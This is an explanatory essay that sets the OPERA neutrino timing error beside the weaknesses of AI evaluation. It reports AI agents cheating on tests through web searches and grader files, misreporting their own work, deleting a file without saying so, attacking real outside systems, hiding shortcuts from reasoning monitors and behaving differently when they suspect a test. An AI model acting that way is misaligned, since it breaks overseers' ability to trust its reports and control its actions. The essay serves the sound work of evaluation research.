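To time the flight, the physicists needed clocks at CERN and Gran Sasso that agreed to within a few nanoseconds. At Gran Sasso, a satellite receiver on the surface sent a timing pulse every millisecond through 8.3 km of optical fibre to the detector's master clock. The pulse took about 41,000 nanoseconds to arrive. The physicists had measured this delay in 2006 and 2007 and believed they knew it to within one nanosecond.

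The final version of *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (Adam, Agafonova and colleagues, 2011) reports that the delay in the timing signal to the master clock was 73 nanoseconds longer when the team measured it again in December 2011. By mid-February they had traced the increase to a badly connected optical cable. Too little light was reaching the device that turned each pulse into an electrical signal, so the device responded late. The master clock therefore ran behind, and neutrinos seemed to arrive early.

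A second fault partly cancelled the first. Between synchronisations, the master clock relied on an oscillator that ran fast by 0.124 parts per million. Over each 0.6-second cycle it gained up to 74 nanoseconds, which made neutrinos seem to arrive late. With both faults corrected, the neutrinos were 6.5 nanoseconds early. The statistical uncertainty was 7.4 nanoseconds, with a further uncertainty of about 8 from the equipment, so the result was consistent with the speed of light.

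Physicists used muons from cosmic rays to work out when the cable had come loose. Some of these muons cross the mountain almost horizontally, passing through OPERA and then through another detector, LVD, about 160 metres away. The time difference between the two detectors jumped in August 2008 and jumped back in December 2011, when the physicists reconnected the cable. The fault had affected all the neutrino data.

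The physicists had compared day with night and strong beams with weak ones, but the cable delayed both sides of every comparison equally. In autumn 2011 they repeated the measurement with the same cable, but with pulses so short that they could match each of 20 neutrinos to its own pulse. These neutrinos appeared to arrive 62.1 nanoseconds early, which seemed to confirm the discovery. After the corrections, they were 1.9 nanoseconds late, with an uncertainty of 3.7 nanoseconds, in agreement with ICARUS, a separate detector in the same laboratory.

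### Why more data does not help

A measurement $x$ of a true value $\mu$ contains two kinds of error:

$$x = \mu + b + \varepsilon$$

The random error $\varepsilon$ differs from one measurement to the next, and its effect on the average shrinks as data accumulate. The systematic error $b$ shifts every measurement by the same amount in the same direction, so more data does not reduce it. A five-sigma threshold limits how often $\varepsilon$ alone will produce a striking result, but it does not protect against $b$. Extra data can even make a false result more likely to pass the threshold, because $b$ stays the same size while the random error shrinks.

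Suppose a faulty grader adds 2 points to the score of a model whose true rate is 70%. Nobody would take much notice on a test of 500 questions, where 2 points is about one standard error, but on 13,000 questions the same error is five standard errors.

Physicists allow for systematic errors, as OPERA did with its 7.4 nanoseconds, but they can only allow for the errors they have thought of. OPERA based its allowance for the fibre delay on an uncertainty of one nanosecond, but the delay was wrong by 73 nanoseconds.

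### Wrong answer keys

An AI test with wrong answers in its key has the same kind of error. Every model is graded against the same key, so repeating the test reproduces the mistake. GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, is a well-studied case. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025), Truong, Tu and colleagues used labels from an earlier review that had found 88 of 997 questions invalid. The model DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from the bottom before that review removed the invalid questions, and second from the top afterwards. When the leading models get nearly everything right, faulty questions can decide their order.

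Checking thousands of questions by hand is slow, so Truong and colleagues look for questions with odd patterns of success and failure. They start from the assumption behind any average score, that one number can summarise a model's ability. This leads to the Rasch model, a standard formula in educational testing:

$$P(\text{model } i \text{ gets question } j \text{ right}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - z_j)}}$$

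Here $\theta_i$ is the model's ability and $z_j$ is the question's difficulty. If the formula holds, better models are more likely to get each question right, so success on any question should correlate with success on the others and with a high total score. A wrong answer key can reverse this correlation, because strong models give the correct answer and are marked wrong, while weaker models sometimes give the key's answer by mistake.

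The researchers calculate three statistics of this kind for each question and send the most suspicious questions to experts. Across nine benchmarks, the experts confirmed faults in up to 84% of the flagged questions. The calculation takes about a minute for 1,000 questions, and a language model can review the flagged questions first to save the experts time.

The method finds many faults quickly, but no single statistic found all the invalid questions in GSM8K. If every model fails a question because the key is wrong, the results contain no pattern to detect. A sound question can also look suspicious if it tests a different skill from the rest, so people still need to read the flagged questions. These reviewers should not know which models would gain from removing a question, or they could bring back the bias that blinding prevents.

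### Tests that measure something else

A test can have an error-free answer key and still not measure the ability it is named for. In *Measuring What Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. They found that many were presented as measures of abstract qualities, such as reasoning or safety, that had no agreed definition. Only 16% of the benchmark papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

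Error bars would improve AI evaluations, but they don't show whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. A model might fail a reasoning test because it misreads long passages, or pass because it was trained on similar puzzles. Scores on Gringras's sycophancy questions differed by almost 20 points depending on whether the model saw answer options, so at least one version must measure something besides sycophancy.

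Physicists can usually check that an instrument responds to the right thing by exposing it to a known source. Evaluators could similarly check a test by comparing its scores with the outcome they are supposed to predict. If models that score well on a coding test don't help programmers finish real work, even a precise score is weaker evidence of coding ability than the test's name suggests.

### Questions the model has already seen

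Contamination pushes scores upwards. If a model has memorised a share $c$ of the answers and gets a fraction $p$ of the other questions right, its score is

$$c + (1-c)\,p$$

A model with a true success rate of 60% that has memorised a tenth of the answers scores 64%. Adaptive reuse can inflate a score even if the developer never sees the questions, but memorisation can do so after a single exposure to the answers.

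The most direct check is to search the training data for passages from the test. Usually only the developer can do this, and a search for exact wording misses translations and paraphrases. Outsiders can give the model the first half of a question and see whether it produces the rest. If it does, that is strong evidence of contamination, but a model that can't reproduce the question may still have memorized the answer. A third check is to compare scores on old and new questions, as with GSM8K and GSM1k.

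Oren and colleagues proposed a neater test in 2023. The order of questions in a published benchmark is often arbitrary, so a model that wasn't trained on the file is no more likely to assign the highest probability to that order than to any other. Evaluators calculate the probability the model assigns to the questions in the published order and in, say, 99 random orders. If the published order has the highest probability, the p-value is 1%. The test requires access to the model's probabilities, and it would not work if the developer shuffled the questions before training.

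An agent with internet access can also find the answers during the test. The US standards agency NIST calls this "solution contamination" when the agent uses information that would not have been available in the situation the test imitates. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) measured how much this and other forms of cheating mattered on 23 cybersecurity tasks. He ran 22 models on every task under each of three prompts and had all 1,518 records audited.

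With the ordinary prompt, the models passed 41.5% of the time, but they passed without cheating only 26.1% of the time. Some cheated by searching the web for published solutions, and others by reading the answer from the test software's files. Telling the models not to cheat, and warning them that cheating meant automatic failure, cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. It also changed how they cheated, as they searched the web less and probed the test software more. Cheating rose in four models, but some of those increases could be chance, since each model had only 23 runs per prompt.

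An evaluator who counted passes without checking for cheating would have overestimated the models' ability by more than half. Blinding the analysts would not have helped, because the models cheated before the analysis began.

### When the model suspects a test

A muon decays the same way whether or not anyone is counting, but a language model may behave differently in a test, because it responds to the text it receives and a test often reads differently from ordinary work. For example, the company in the scenario may have only three employees, or the inbox may contain nothing but the incriminating email. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), inconsistent tool responses can also give a test away. Training data also includes writing about AI tests, and developers train models on tasks that resemble tests.

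Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. The model's expectations can affect the result of an evaluation, just as a patient's can in a medical trial, and hiding the result from the analysts does not prevent this.

In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported tests of a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This makes it hard to treat the tests as samples of how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. But a model can consider that it might be in a test without believing it, and even a model that believes it may not act differently.

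To learn about behaviour in use, evaluators need more numbers. Let $q$ be the share of test cases in which a model suspects a test, and $q'$ the same share in ordinary use. Let $r_s$ be its rate of bad behaviour when it suspects a test and $r_u$ the rate when it doesn't. If the situations are otherwise alike,

$$R_{\text{use}} - R_{\text{test}} = (q - q')(r_u - r_s)$$

The 96% figure gives only $q$. The test result carries over to real use if the model behaves the same whether or not it suspects a test, or if it suspects a test just as often during real work.

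A small experiment suggests that the behavioural difference can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a task that tempts them to take a forbidden shortcut. Telling the model, in one added line, that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, while the older Fable 5.1's rate went from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. The added line may also have worked partly as a reminder to behave well.

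Suppose a model cheats in 34% of cases when it does not suspect a test and in 7% when it does, and that it suspects a test in 96% of test cases. The test would show a cheating rate of about 8%. The rate in real work would be about 31% if the model suspected a test in 10% of cases there, and just under 10% if it suspected one in 90%.

Suspicion also reduces the number of useful runs. If a model had no failures in 1,000 runs but suspected a test in 960 of them, only 40 runs are direct evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, and the 95% upper limit on the failure rate rises from 0.30% to 7.2%. The higher limit holds only if evaluators can tell which 40 runs those are, and a model may suspect a test without mentioning it.

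Anthropic has tried to measure such silent suspicion by examining the model's internal activity. In its audits, 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts contained signs that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company published little or nothing about how the behaviour changed or by how much. The objection is fair because readers can't correct a safety score without knowing which way it is biased.

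The bias doesn't always make a model look safer. Between January and July 2026, Claude models broke into real outside systems during several cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In a separate case at AISI, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test.

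*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the AISI case in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The paper advises evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Models now mention this possibility so often that evaluators could otherwise dismiss almost any bad result.

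A single correction factor is therefore unlikely to work. Evaluators could instead run each important test with and without a cue that it is a test, assigning the cue at random, and publish both rates. Replaying real work with realistic tools would also help, though evaluators can't be sure whether a model has detected the replay.

### Scores under pressure

Developers train models to earn high scores, and a model can sometimes earn them without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. The security company Gray Swan measures it in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each agent goes through 25 scenarios, with every variant repeated five times. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without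 reporting it.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated in 18.6%, and the older Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. These differences are too large to be chance, so the same capability score may be far more trustworthy for one model than for another. A low rate is harder to interpret, because the model may be honest, may have recognised the test, or may have hidden its cheating from the grader.

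In peralice's tests, Fable 5.2 at first looked almost perfectly honest. When the grader reported cheating, peralice suspected a bug in the grader, because the model's account of its work sounded reasonable. A closer reading showed that the model had misstated the numbers in its own code.

AISI found attempts to cheat in all five OpenAI and Anthropic models it tested on cybersecurity tasks, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI treats its figures as lower bounds because its monitor may miss some attempts. In one task that a configuration error had made impossible, a model set off a security alert by running code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's test systems.

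Many monitors look for such behaviour in a model's written reasoning, but training can make that reasoning less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

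A monitor that counted only the openly discussed shortcuts would have shown a large improvement. The analysts would have been misled even if they had fixed their counting rule in advance, hidden the result until the end and made only one comparison. This happened by accident in one run, not in a controlled experiment, so other changes during training may have contributed. But it is a good reason for Google's practice of not penalising what a model writes in its reasoning.

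Evaluators who have tested a monitor with planted flaws have to repeat the test with newly planted flaws if later training changes how a model describes its shortcuts.

### What a score should be compared with

Physicists can simulate data that contain no signal and count how often chance alone would produce their result. Evaluators seldom have an agreed version of "no signal". On 500 questions with four options each, a model that guesses at random scores 25% on average, with a standard error of 1.9 points. A score of 40% is nearly eight standard errors higher, which rules out random guessing, but the model may have memorised some answers or eliminated badly written options.

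| Null hypothesis | What a higher score rules out | What could still explain it |
|---|---|---|
| The model guesses at random | Pure luck | Clues in the options; memorised answers |
| The new model is no better than the old one | A chance difference between them | A better scaffold; contamination |
| AI helps people no more than the internet does | A chance difference between the groups | Unusual participants or tasks |
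| The model knows only the published answers | Memory of those answers, if the questions are new | Practice on the same template |

A permutation test, which shuffles two models' grades, gives a sound null distribution only for whether the models differ on these items. It can't give one for a model that lacks the ability being tested but has seen the test, because nobody knows how such a model would answer. For a safety test, evaluators would need to know how a harmless model behaves across thousands of odd situations, including how often it does something that only looks suspicious.

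Evaluators can state several null hypotheses before the test and report the result against each. A claim that a model can reason would be stronger if the model's score was better than guessing and stayed high both on new questions and after the evaluators removed clues from the answer options. Each of these results would rule out one rival explanation, and readers could also see which explanations the evaluators never tested.

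### How long a result stays valid

When physicists exclude a particle, the exclusion usually lasts. The lower limit of 114.4 GeV on the Higgs boson's mass still held when the Large Hadron Collider found the particle near 126 GeV.

An AI exclusion applies only to the model, scaffold and level of effort tested. The developer may later update the model or give it new tools, and users may find better prompts. Even with the same weights, better elicitation can reveal abilities that the first test missed. In Gringras's experiment, one change of scaffold lowered the share of safe answers by 7.3 points. A developer who had shown a failure rate below 0.3% with the old scaffold could not assume that this limit held with the new one. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate sections on elicitation and deliberate underperformance, both of which affect how far a reassuring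 result can be trusted.

Developers could publish each limit with the conditions under which it lapses. A new version or scaffold would trigger a new test. A new prompting technique would require a new test only if it might raise a dangerous capability, since one that lowers the capability can't undermine the limit.

Physicists might reply that they face similar problems. Their backgrounds are often uncertain, as the dispute over the curve at 750 GeV showed, and their detectors change. OPERA measured its fibre delay correctly in 2007, but the value was no longer correct by the end of August 2008, and nobody noticed for more than three years.

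This reply is largely right about faults in the test itself. Evaluators can keep an old open-weight model frozen and run it alongside every new one, as a fixed reference like the cosmic muons. If the old model's score drops from 62% to 58% after an update to the grading software, the test has changed, since the model is the same. Evaluators can also ask a second team to write its own questions and software, so that a single fault like the loose cable doesn't affect both teams' results.

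Muons could calibrate the detector for other muons because a muon in 2011 was identical to a muon in 2008. AI models change between versions, so a frozen model can reveal a broken grader but not whether a newer model was trained on the questions or recognises that it is being tested. Checking a result with a second team has a similar limit. ICARUS could correct OPERA because neutrinos behave the same way in both detectors. Two AI evaluators with entirely separate equipment could agree closely and both be wrong if the model recognised both tests.
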